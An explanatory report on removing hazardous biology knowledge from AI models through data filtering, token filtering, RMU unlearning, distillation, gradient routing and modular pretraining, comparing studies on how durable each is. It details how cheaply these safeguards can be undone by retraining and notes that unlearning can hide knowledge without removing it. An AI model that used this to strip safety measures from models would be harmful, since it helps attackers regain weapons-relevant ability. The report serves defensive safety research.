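As models get better at reasoning, they can derive more from the documents a filter leaves in. For example, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code, work that scientists usually do with specialized biology models.

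*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins meant to bind to a chosen spot on one of five human proteins. A partner laboratory tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (about 11%) showed evidence of binding. Specialized tools still handled some key steps. OpenAI wrote that the models' reasoning and code suggested they were drawing on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology (quoted in らぼまる, *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表*, 2026).

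These proteins were new, so no documents describing them existed for a filter to remove. To prevent a model from designing them, a developer would have needed to remove enough general science to make the model bad at protein design as a whole. This is the school chemistry problem at a much higher level. But OpenAI's result doesn't show what a filtered model could do, because GPT-6.2 had presumably learned from a large literature on protein design and might have done much worse without it.

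The laboratory was also essential. Nearly nine in ten of the designs showed no evidence of binding, and it took an experiment to find out which ones worked. *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026) describes an earlier project in which Anthropic's Claude had a higher success rate. About 27% of the designs (354 of 1,320) bound their targets, but an outside company still had to make and test all 1,320.

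Some facts can be worked out from general principles, as the formulas of many simple molecules can. Filtering out documents that state these facts is unlikely to keep them from a model that reasons well, unless the developer also removes the principles.

Other facts are too arbitrary to derive. A virus's genome is a string of thousands of letters whose exact order is partly the result of evolutionary accidents, so no one could reconstruct it from a biology textbook. Bogen and colleagues accept that developers may be able to remove data of this kind, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. Filtering can plausibly keep such details out of a model's weights, especially if only a few documents contain them, but users may still be able to find them online.

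Many important facts in biology come from measurement, and it is less clear whether removing the documents that report them also removes the knowledge. The H5N1 virologists learned which mutations kept appearing by watching the virus spread among animals. A model trained without their paper might produce plausible candidates based on other influenza research, but confirming them would require experiments like theirs.

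To take a harmless example with invented numbers, suppose one of 1,000 possible additives will stabilize an industrial enzyme, and a published paper names it. Someone who has the paper needs a single test to confirm the result, while someone without it who tests the additives in random order needs about 500 on average. Now suppose a model that never saw the paper can reason its way to a shortlist of 20 that includes the right additive. An experimenter with that shortlist needs about ten tests on average, so filtering out the paper adds only about ten tests instead of about 500.

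How much of an obstacle ten tests are depends on what each one requires. A chemist might finish them in a day, but if each one needed live animals, a secure laboratory and months of skilled labour, many would-be attackers would give up. Better reasoning therefore reduces the value of withholding a measured fact, but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

Removing documents is even less of an obstacle if the model can learn from experiments as they happen. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a project in which GPT-5 directed experiments to improve protein production. Using only its training data and the laboratory results, the model suggested several useful ingredients, including ribose, before it had access to a preprint that independently reported the same substances were critical. A developer who had filtered out that preprint would therefore have gained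 very little.

Supporters of filtering can reply that a model also needs enough material to derive facts from. The models in *Connecting the Dots* could identify a city because they had thousands of distances, and they would probably have failed with only a handful. A filter that removes most of a specialized field, and not just its most alarming papers, may leave a model without enough to reason from. This is a better argument for filtering than hoping to delete individual facts, but such a broad filter would also make the model less useful to legitimate researchers.

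### What policymakers usually want

Bogen and colleagues argue that people who ask for unlearning often care more about suppression. A studio that objects to a model's pictures of Spider-Man mostly wants the pictures to stop. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) similarly think that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while controlling harmful knowledge may require only suppression.

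There are exceptions besides child abuse images. If a company used someone's records without their consent, it may have to remove those records even if the model would never reproduce them.

Bogen and colleagues also warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". They compare models to personal computers, noting that nobody has managed to build one that runs every program except harmful ones. They point out that a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it can't do much besides make toast. They suggest that a judge or regulator might expect a company to make its best efforts to remove specific data and suppress related outputs, and then not seek massive fines if something similar still gets through.

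That standard suits copyright better than weapons, because fixing a filter can't undo a pandemic. The point about what policymakers want still holds for most hazardous knowledge. A government worried about H5N1 cares whether the weights contain the paper only insofar as that could help an attacker.

An attacker can run an open-weight model without output filters. So even a government that only wants to stop the model from giving dangerous answers may have to ask the developer to remove training data, and accept that the model might still derive some of those answers.

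## What filtering the training data achieves

Several research teams have trained matched sets of models from scratch, some on a full dataset and some on a filtered copy, to see what the filtered models fail to learn. All of them tested proxy knowledge, meaning harmless stand-ins such as published facts about pathogens, ordinary medicine or the proteins of viruses, rather than real weapons instructions. In each experiment, the filtered models were worse at the chosen subject and roughly as good at most others. The results varied much more in how much retraining a filtered model needed to learn what it had missed.

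### Building a filter

O'Brien and colleagues ran more than 400 million documents through their two-step filter. To build its blocklist, they had a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject they wanted to remove. This gave them about 6,000 terms that rarely appear in other writing. The first step could clear most of the documents with very little computation because it only looked up words.

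A blocklist is bad at distinguishing a paper on airborne H5N1 from a history of the 1918 flu, so the team used the classifier for that. They trained it on about 198,000 examples, including everyday text and documents on general biology and the unwanted subject. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 specialized chips, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model.

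The developer also has to choose the classifier's threshold. Suppose that 400,000 documents in a collection of 400 million are hazardous (all numbers here are invented). At a lenient setting, the classifier catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so it misses 20,000 hazardous documents and discards about 4 million harmless ones. At a stricter setting, it catches 99% and wrongly flags 5%, so it misses 4,000 and discards about 20 million. The stricter setting discards about 1,000 more harmless documents for each additional hazardous document it catches.

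The blocklist limits this waste, because the classifier can't wrongly discard a document it never sees. But the documents a filter does discard by mistake are mostly about biology and medicine, because these look most like the material it targets. In one version of their dataset, O'Brien and colleagues compensated by adding documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so that the model still trained on a normal amount of science.

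Engineers often summarize a classifier's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous documents it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues compared six methods. The company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, working from written rules, scored highest, at 0.96, but cost too much to run over a whole pretraining dataset. They instead used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

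The team also had Sonnet double-check what the small model flagged. Judging by its F1 score, the combined filter should have been more accurate, but models trained on its output knew slightly more about weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect the F1 scores were misleading because the team measured them on model-written documents, which may not resemble real web pages. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its classifier's score alone, and has to train a model on the filtered data and test it.

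### What the filtered models failed to learn

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, or individual weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strong filter removed every document that the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage richer in science and instruction. It would almost certainly have removed the H5N1 paper, along with a lot of harmless writing about disease. A weaker version added the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

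The unfiltered model correctly answered about half of the questions in WMDP-Bio, where guessing would get a quarter right. But someone who always picks the longest answer would score 46%, so the team made two harder versions of the test. In one, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rated each answer separately without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but still beat chance, perhaps by spotting which options looked plausible.

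Filtering did not lower the models' scores on general knowledge, common sense, reading, or high-school and college biology. The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of the comparison because those subjects overlap too much with the material they had removed. This was a sensible way to look for accidental damage, but it means the benchmarks give little evidence of what a working virologist would lose.

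The effect at Anthropic was much smaller. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of medium-sized models and tested them on multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological and other weapons-related subjects. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

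The unfiltered model would answer about 34 of 100 questions correctly, and the filtered model about 31. The difference is larger than the measurement error, and the team found no significant loss in chemistry and biology, general knowledge, code or prose. But the unfiltered model scored so low that the experiment could not have shown a large effect.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by replacing the dangerous documents with false ones. They had a language model rewrite the removed papers, either with errors that a layperson would miss or with so many changes that the papers became nonsense. Training on these false papers often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough biology vocabulary from the false papers to make better guesses.

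### Filtering words instead of documents

In 2019 the developers of GPT-2, an early language model, trained it on web pages selected for being in English. The model still learned some basic French, because the English pages occasionally contained quoted French sentences. Rathi and Radford give this as a reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents.

The researchers tested the idea by trying to remove models' medical ability while preserving their ability in biology, the closest field to medicine. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One version of the filter let a model read medical words but not learn to predict them. A stricter version also replaced the words with a placeholder. They varied how much text the filters removed, from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents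 did.

The token classifier was less accurate at its own task than the document classifier, with an F1 score of 0.89 against 0.94. It was still the better filter because each mistake affected only a few words.

Rathi and Radford report their main result as a compute slowdown, which they calculate from a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a piece of text. Loss falls along a fairly predictable curve as developers use more computing power for training. The researchers measured a filtered model's loss on medical articles, then used the curve for unfiltered models to find how much computing power would produce the same loss. If the filtered model took 30 units of computing power to train and an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with one unit, the slowdown is 30-fold.

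After document filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with roughly one-thirtieth of the computing power. After the stricter form of token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

The 7,000-fold figure describes learning medicine from a dataset with the medicine taken out. An attacker would use medical text, so the figure doesn't measure how much computing power they would need to restore the missing knowledge. It also appears to be extrapolated beyond the models the researchers trained. They increased training data in proportion to model size, so computing power grew roughly with the square of model size. An unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the largest budget would have only about 20 million parameters,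 well below the smallest model in their series. The 30-fold figure falls within the range they trained.

Other tests confirmed the loss of ability. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Another AI system graded answers to people's common health questions and judged a token-filtered model correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One of the token-filtered model's answers began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

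The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter, which is encouraging for using them on larger models. But when the researchers deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Fewer people can recognize weapons knowledge than medical knowledge, so labelling errors are likely to be more common for weapons.

A developer with a poor classifier can partly compensate by removing far more text. A filter meant to remove medicine but keep biology, for example, then removes nearly all the medicine and only some of the biology, and a large model can learn the biology from what is left. Rathi and Radford found that removing more text works better as models grow, but that very aggressive filters made their models worse at everything.

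### How much retraining the ignorance survives

A publisher of open weights needs to know how much retraining it takes for a model to learn what was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The models trained on filtered data withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

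The effect of filtering also lasted through retraining on harmless text. Companies often train open-weight models further on their own documents without intending to weaken the safeguards. When the researchers retrained their models on encyclopedia articles, the safeguards added after pretraining quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous subject did not increase.

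Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, said in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, describing 300 million tokens as "not a very large amount" and pointing out that anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could continue for thousands more at little extra cost. The experiment also ended at 10,000 steps, which is the length of the longest test and not a measured limit.

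In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full run of that test would cost about $50 in computing time, and that someone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues considered an obstacle to obtain. The harmless WMDP datasets and tests together cost more than $200,000 to make, and a hazardous collection might require rarer expertise. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how much the quality of such a collection matters.

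A newer experiment suggests that the effect of filtering can be undone much sooner. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of a pretraining dataset and trained models of up to about a billion parameters on the rest. Their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of one novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

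Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model against some of the removed documents. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, while their smallest needed only three times as many. The model also got somewhat worse at biology, and 2.1 million tokens is still very little text. But the experiment shows that a developer can make a subject harder to learn later, in addition to leaving it out of the training data.

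### When the answer is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use missing information when a user supplies it. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a layperson but easy for anyone who has the abstract. The closed-book version gave the models only the question. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, which also included the abstract.

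Circuit-breaking trains a finished model so that text on a chosen subject disrupts the model's internal processing. Filtered models with this extra training often failed to answer even when given the abstract. But none of the defences, alone or combined, held up when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text.

A filtered model can still use text supplied to it, which can be an advantage for a company that hosts its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter dual-use biology out of the training data, then connect the model to a specialist library only for users the company trusts. The vaccine laboratory would get help with the H5N1 paper, the general public would not, and the company would not have to train two models. How well this worked would depend on the company's checks on its users, and on whether a filtered model could use the library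 as skilfully as one trained on the subject.

### Models that read proteins

AI models that specialize in biology are usually open-weight and much smaller than leading chatbots. ESM-2, for example, is a family of models trained on proteins written as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. The models learn by trying to fill in missing letters. Scientists can use the trained models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein.

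Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained new ESM-2 models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and any closely related proteins from other organisms, which together made up 4.8% of the dataset. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%.

Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse on those proteins, and the gap widened with model size, but it hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The researchers measured the correlation between each model's predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

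The loss varied widely between viruses. Most of it was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Nine tests on the influenza family showed almost no change, so the average is of little use to a developer worried about H5N1. The models tended to lose most on the families that unfiltered models handled best, which makes sense, since a filter can't remove an ability the model wouldn't have had anyway.

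The researchers then trained the filtered models on the proteins they had left out. The largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart at predicting viral proteins after an estimated $47 to $79 of computing time, and smaller models cost less to retrain. The retraining slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins but improved performance on viral ones by far more.

Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The developers of Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, omits many viral proteins.

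Maiwald and colleagues cite earlier work in which retraining Evo 2 on genomes missing from its training data improved some of its dual-use abilities. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody could tell how much of the lost ability had returned. The ESM-2 experiments were designed to measure this. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* similarly reports that retraining models that learn from genomes can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases.

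GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse biological models but does not stop them. It also warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards. The computing costs of retraining a biological model are already low, and with this help, a lack of skill may also become less of an obstacle in future.

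### Why the durability results differ

The three experiments that report an amount of retraining give very different figures:

| Study | Largest model | Material removed | Test of recovery | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | Answering factual questions | Resisted about 300 million tokens, the most tried |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters | Medicine | Predicting medical text | Recovered after about 0.1 million tokens |
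| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins | Predicting viral proteins | Recovered within 1.4 billion tokens |

O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as a durable safeguard, mainly in comparison with safeguards that fail almost at once. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable, judging it by whether an attacker could afford to undo it. They disagree even though the retraining would cost less than $100 in both cases and the largest protein model probably needed more tokens to recover than O'Brien and colleagues ever tried.

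How long filtering works also depends heavily on how easily someone can get the missing data. Most of the viral proteins that Maiwald and colleagues removed are in public databases, in the form a model needs, so they reasonably excluded the cost of finding them from their estimate. Someone who wanted to teach a language model about weapons would have to find scattered documents and judge which were accurate. Filtering is likely to last longest where good data is scarce, and governments could make it last longer by restricting access to the data. The protein results give some support to restricting access, because learning about one family of viruses did little to help the models with another.

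The different tests probably explain most of the gap between O'Brien and colleagues' results and those of Glarou and Jaggi. A model can get better at predicting medical text without learning much medicine. After reading a few hundred abstracts, it might predict that "randomized" will come before "controlled trial" and that a results section will contain percentages. But to answer a question about which drug treats a disease, it needs a particular fact. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than a model trained with filtering alone, long after it had matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical text.

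The size of the subject also affects how durable filtering is. Medicine is a very large subject, and it shares much of its vocabulary and science with the biology that Glarou and Jaggi kept. Their filtered models may have needed only a little medical text to connect things they had already half learned. Narrow facts about particular pathogens have less support in the rest of a dataset, but a narrow subject also takes fewer documents to teach. For a single finding, such as the list of H5N1 mutations, durability hardly matters, because anyone able to train it back into the model must already have it.

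The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether larger models are harder to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a bigger fraction of their original training to recover, but Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller one. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. It isn't safe to extend either trend to a model hundreds of times larger.

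### What small models can't show

The value of filtering depends on how often a filtered model would still give dangerous help, and none of these experiments measured that. A multiple-choice score shows whether a model recalls facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that causing harm may also require abilities that WMDP-Bio doesn't test, such as interpreting images and using software tools. A model might fail the test and still help someone work out why an experiment went wrong, or pass it and be of little practical use.

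The models were also far weaker than current leading ones. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter models were weaker than others of their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the hazardous questions and used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. These models had not been trained to hold a conversation, reason through a problem or carry out research.

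Within the range tested so far, filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a handful of documents that the filter missed, or from a few examples found with a search tool. In the invented example of 400 million documents, the stricter filter missed 4,000 hazardous ones. A leading model might learn most of what mattered from those, even if a small model would learn almost nothing.

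Filters also select text by subject, which only approximates what developers want to remove. A page about pathogens can teach a model nothing useful, while a page on laboratory statistics might improve its ability to plan experiments of every kind. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. The framework still ranks filtering among the most durable defences available for open-weight models and recommends combining it with other defences.

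Experiments on small models can show that one filter is better than another, or that filtering withstands the same test for longer than another safeguard, but not that a filtered version of a leading model would be safe to publish. A company could get better evidence by training two large models that differed only in their data, then having biologists use both for difficult but harmless laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they tested the results.

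Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even if very capable models can work around it. A model that already knows a dangerous method can state it in a sentence, while one that has to work it out from general science, or from papers it has just looked up, will probably need to reason at length. That reasoning gives a monitoring system much more text in which to detect the problem. This only helps if someone runs the monitor, and a person who has downloaded the model's weights has no reason to run one.

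## Taking knowledge out of a trained model

A developer can also train a model on the H5N1 paper and then try to remove what the model learned from it. Unlearning appeals to developers because they can do it after seeing what the model knows, without repeating an expensive pretraining run. With some newer methods, developers prepare for the removal during pretraining by controlling where in the model the dangerous knowledge is stored, then delete or disconnect that part.

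### How RMU works

Researchers often use RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) as the standard for comparison. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the WMDP tests.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU adjusts the weights so that the activations for hazardous text become useless to later layers, while leaving the activations for other text mostly unchanged.

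The training algorithm does this by making a quantity, the loss, as small as possible. In RMU the loss has two parts:

forget loss = average squared distance between *a* and *c* × *u*, over hazardous text

retain loss = average squared distance between *a* and *a*₀, over ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

Here *a* is the model's activations at one chosen layer, and *a*₀ is the original model's activations for the same text. The direction *u* is random but fixed, *c* sets how large the activations should become, and *α* sets how much weight to give preserving the model's other abilities.

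The training rewards the model for producing the same large, meaningless pattern on a passage from the H5N1 paper, whatever the passage reports. It also rewards the model for processing a Wikipedia article about herons exactly as it did before. Neither part of the loss measures whether the H5N1 findings are still in the weights.

RMU did very well on the usual tests. When Li and colleagues applied it to Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter chatbot, the model's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a broad test of academic subjects fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. RMU was less precise on harmless subjects closely related to the hazardous ones, and a smaller model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. The team did not try RMU on chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

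They also looked for signs that the knowledge had survived. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak that had worked on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps still produced gibberish on the RMU version after 2,500. However, the team tried it on only one biology question and one security question. RMU had also changed just three layers, and Li and colleagues conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Ren and colleagues classify it as a suppression method.

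### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A low score can't show whether a model has lost a fact or can no longer express it, because the wrong answers are the same in both cases. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal by a thought experiment. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had truly lost the date would end up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. Mathematically, the weights and the answer would share no information.

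Nobody can directly check whether unlearning has removed a fact from a model, so Deeb and Roger designed an approximate test. They took a set of facts that a model had learned in pretraining, such as the years of major 20th-century events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and asked it about the rest. The facts were independent, so learning when the World Health Organization was founded would not help the model work out the date of the first Moon landing. If unlearning had removed the dates, the model could only guess the ones left out of retraining.

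Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter model, using dates, general academic questions and a version of WMDP. In every case, retraining brought the unlearned model to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions had four options and guessing alone earns 25%. If the original model scored 65%, for example, 88% of that would be about 57%, which is 80% of the original's lead over guessing. By either measure, most of the information was still in the model. On the dates, strengthening RMU didn't prevent the recovery, even when it ruined the model's performance on other tasks.

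The test can expose hidden knowledge, but it cannot prove that the knowledge is gone. A method that hid each fact in a separate place might pass, because recovering some facts would not help recover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which cannot be divided into independent facts.

For a publisher of open weights, this result is worse than the finding that unlearning wears off quickly. An attacker must already know the H5N1 mutations to train them into a filtered model, but might recover them from an RMU model by retraining it on other public virology data.

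Rathi and Radford compared RMU with filtering, using medicine as the unwanted subject. They retrained each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the stricter form of token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing the milder form took three times as many, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many.

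The last of these is a small advantage for a method that requires the developer to classify the whole dataset before training. O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold gap between document filtering and safeguards added after pretraining, but they tested factual questions and removed a much narrower subject. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between RMU and every kind of filtering widened as models grew, so 1.5 may understate the difference for a large model.

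### Copying the behaviour into a new model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, by matching the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses distillation to show how little a model's outputs reveal about its weights.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new model with random starting weights, also trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean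 about as slowly as the English-only model did.

A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of Korean or virology doesn't usually have a teacher model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress the unwanted ability in a trained model, then distilled that model into a new student. The student learned the abilities the teacher still showed but not the suppressed one. In some of the experiments, it resisted retraining almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

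Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

damaged weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *α* × *β* × random noise

Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger *α* destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes more computing power to repair. (This *α* is unrelated to the one in RMU.) At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computing power, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

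That cost comes on top of training the original model. But AI companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they could unlearn first at little extra cost. The quality of the student also depends on the quality of its teacher. In an arithmetic test meant to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU produced a poor teacher, and the student was less robust. Korean also made up half the training data in the language experiment, whereas weapons knowledge is a tiny and poorly marked part of a real dataset. But the team also found that distillation made unlearning more robust on WMDP, which is a closer stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

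### Knowledge in a part that can be deleted

Unlearning is difficult partly because ordinary training spreads knowledge through the whole model. After each batch of text, the algorithm calculates a gradient and uses it to adjust every weight to improve the model's predictions. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking some of these changes, so that text on a chosen subject alters only a chosen part of the model. The developer can delete that part when training ends.

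In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to a small part of its first eight layers. They deleted that part and then retrained the model on virology. Its loss in predicting text was still 0.182 higher on a hazardous biology set, but only 0.032 higher on general educational text. The effect extended well beyond the 20 tokens, which suggests that related knowledge had also collected in the deleted part.

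Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version that sorts the training text into three groups:

- Text labelled as hazardous changes only the part set aside for it.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with that part switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
- Text with no confident label trains the whole model in the normal way.

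The unlabelled group matters most because it will include the dangerous documents that a classifier misses. To measure how much a model learns from such documents, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the hazardous subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model trained on 144 million tokens of this unlabelled Spanish. After the researchers deleted the Spanish part of the model, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many.

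Most of what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish text still ended up in the part meant for Spanish. The researchers think this happens because, once labelled examples have taught one part of a model to handle Spanish, that part does most of the processing of any Spanish text, so training changes it the most. Less leaked into the rest of the model as they increased its size from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, routing would have an important advantage over filtering in large models. But a model with 64 million parameters is tiny, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than dangerous virology is from ordinary virology.

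In a second, more realistic experiment, the team trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology by routing, using Wikipedia's own imperfect topic labels. Afterwards the model predicted biology articles about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computing power. Filtering removed almost as much, leaving the model at 4–5%. The methods differed more on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, where routing left the model at 62% by the same measure and a strict filter that removed those articles too left it at 33%. Routing reduced efficiency on general knowledge by about 5%.

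The routed model also resisted retraining as well as the strictly filtered one did. Both needed about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds of all the biology in the original dataset, to catch up with a model that had trained on everything. A model treated with RMU needed 13 million.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach from knowledge to unwanted behaviour that models pick up in reinforcement learning.

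### One training run, several models

Because the developer deletes the hazardous part of the model after training, one training run can produce both a full model for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Li and colleagues had already suggested such a pair for unlearning, in which approved virologists and security professionals would get the original model.

Routing may leave the full model weak at biology. In the version that removed biology best, the full model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power, probably because so little of the model could learn from biology text. When Shilov and colleagues loosened the restrictions and enlarged the hazardous part, the full model's figure rose to 70%. The reduced model then kept more biology too, at 12%, compared with 5% for filtering. A vaccine laboratory would much prefer the looser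 version, though it would make the public's model a little less safe.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a model so that knowledge could be removed after training. They added four small modules to every layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Virology text always changed the virology module but changed the shared weights only half the time. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run yields 16 possible models. Five of these performed about the same as five models trained separately on filtered data, on both the kept and the removed subjects, for a fifth of the training compute. The results held for models of up to five billion parameters, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the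 largest sizes.

In a repeat of the experiment with half the labels missing, the filtered models did as well on the supposedly removed subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. The models with modules did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. Modules clearly worked better, but a model at 60% still knows a good deal about those subjects, and a developer who missed half the dangerous documents would not have a safe model by either method.

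A simpler design did nearly as well when the labels were complete. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject. One of the main complaints about filtering was that a company would have to pretrain twice to serve two groups of users, and with this design it may not have to. The add-ons interfered with one another when several were on at once, and the researchers warn that an add-on may be too small to learn a subject with a lot of training text.

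All these models had only been pretrained. Nobody knows whether the separation would survive post-training, which could strengthen it or spread the knowledge back through the shared weights. The retraining test was mild, using about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of what was removed.

If the separation does hold, output controls alone may no longer be the cheaper choice. In the earlier example with invented numbers, filtering cost $60 million a year, including $40 million in losses to legitimate users, and output controls cost $50 million. Suppose vetted laboratories, which bore $30 million of the users' losses, can now use the full model. If the reduced model is as safe as the filtered one, the total falls to $30 million, less than the cost of output controls.

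That assumes no attacker gets the full model. If one of the ten malicious users passed the vetting and the full model had no output controls, the expected cost would rise to $128 million. With controls that fail 5% of the time, it would be $33 million. So the company would still need output controls on the full model, but for far fewer users.

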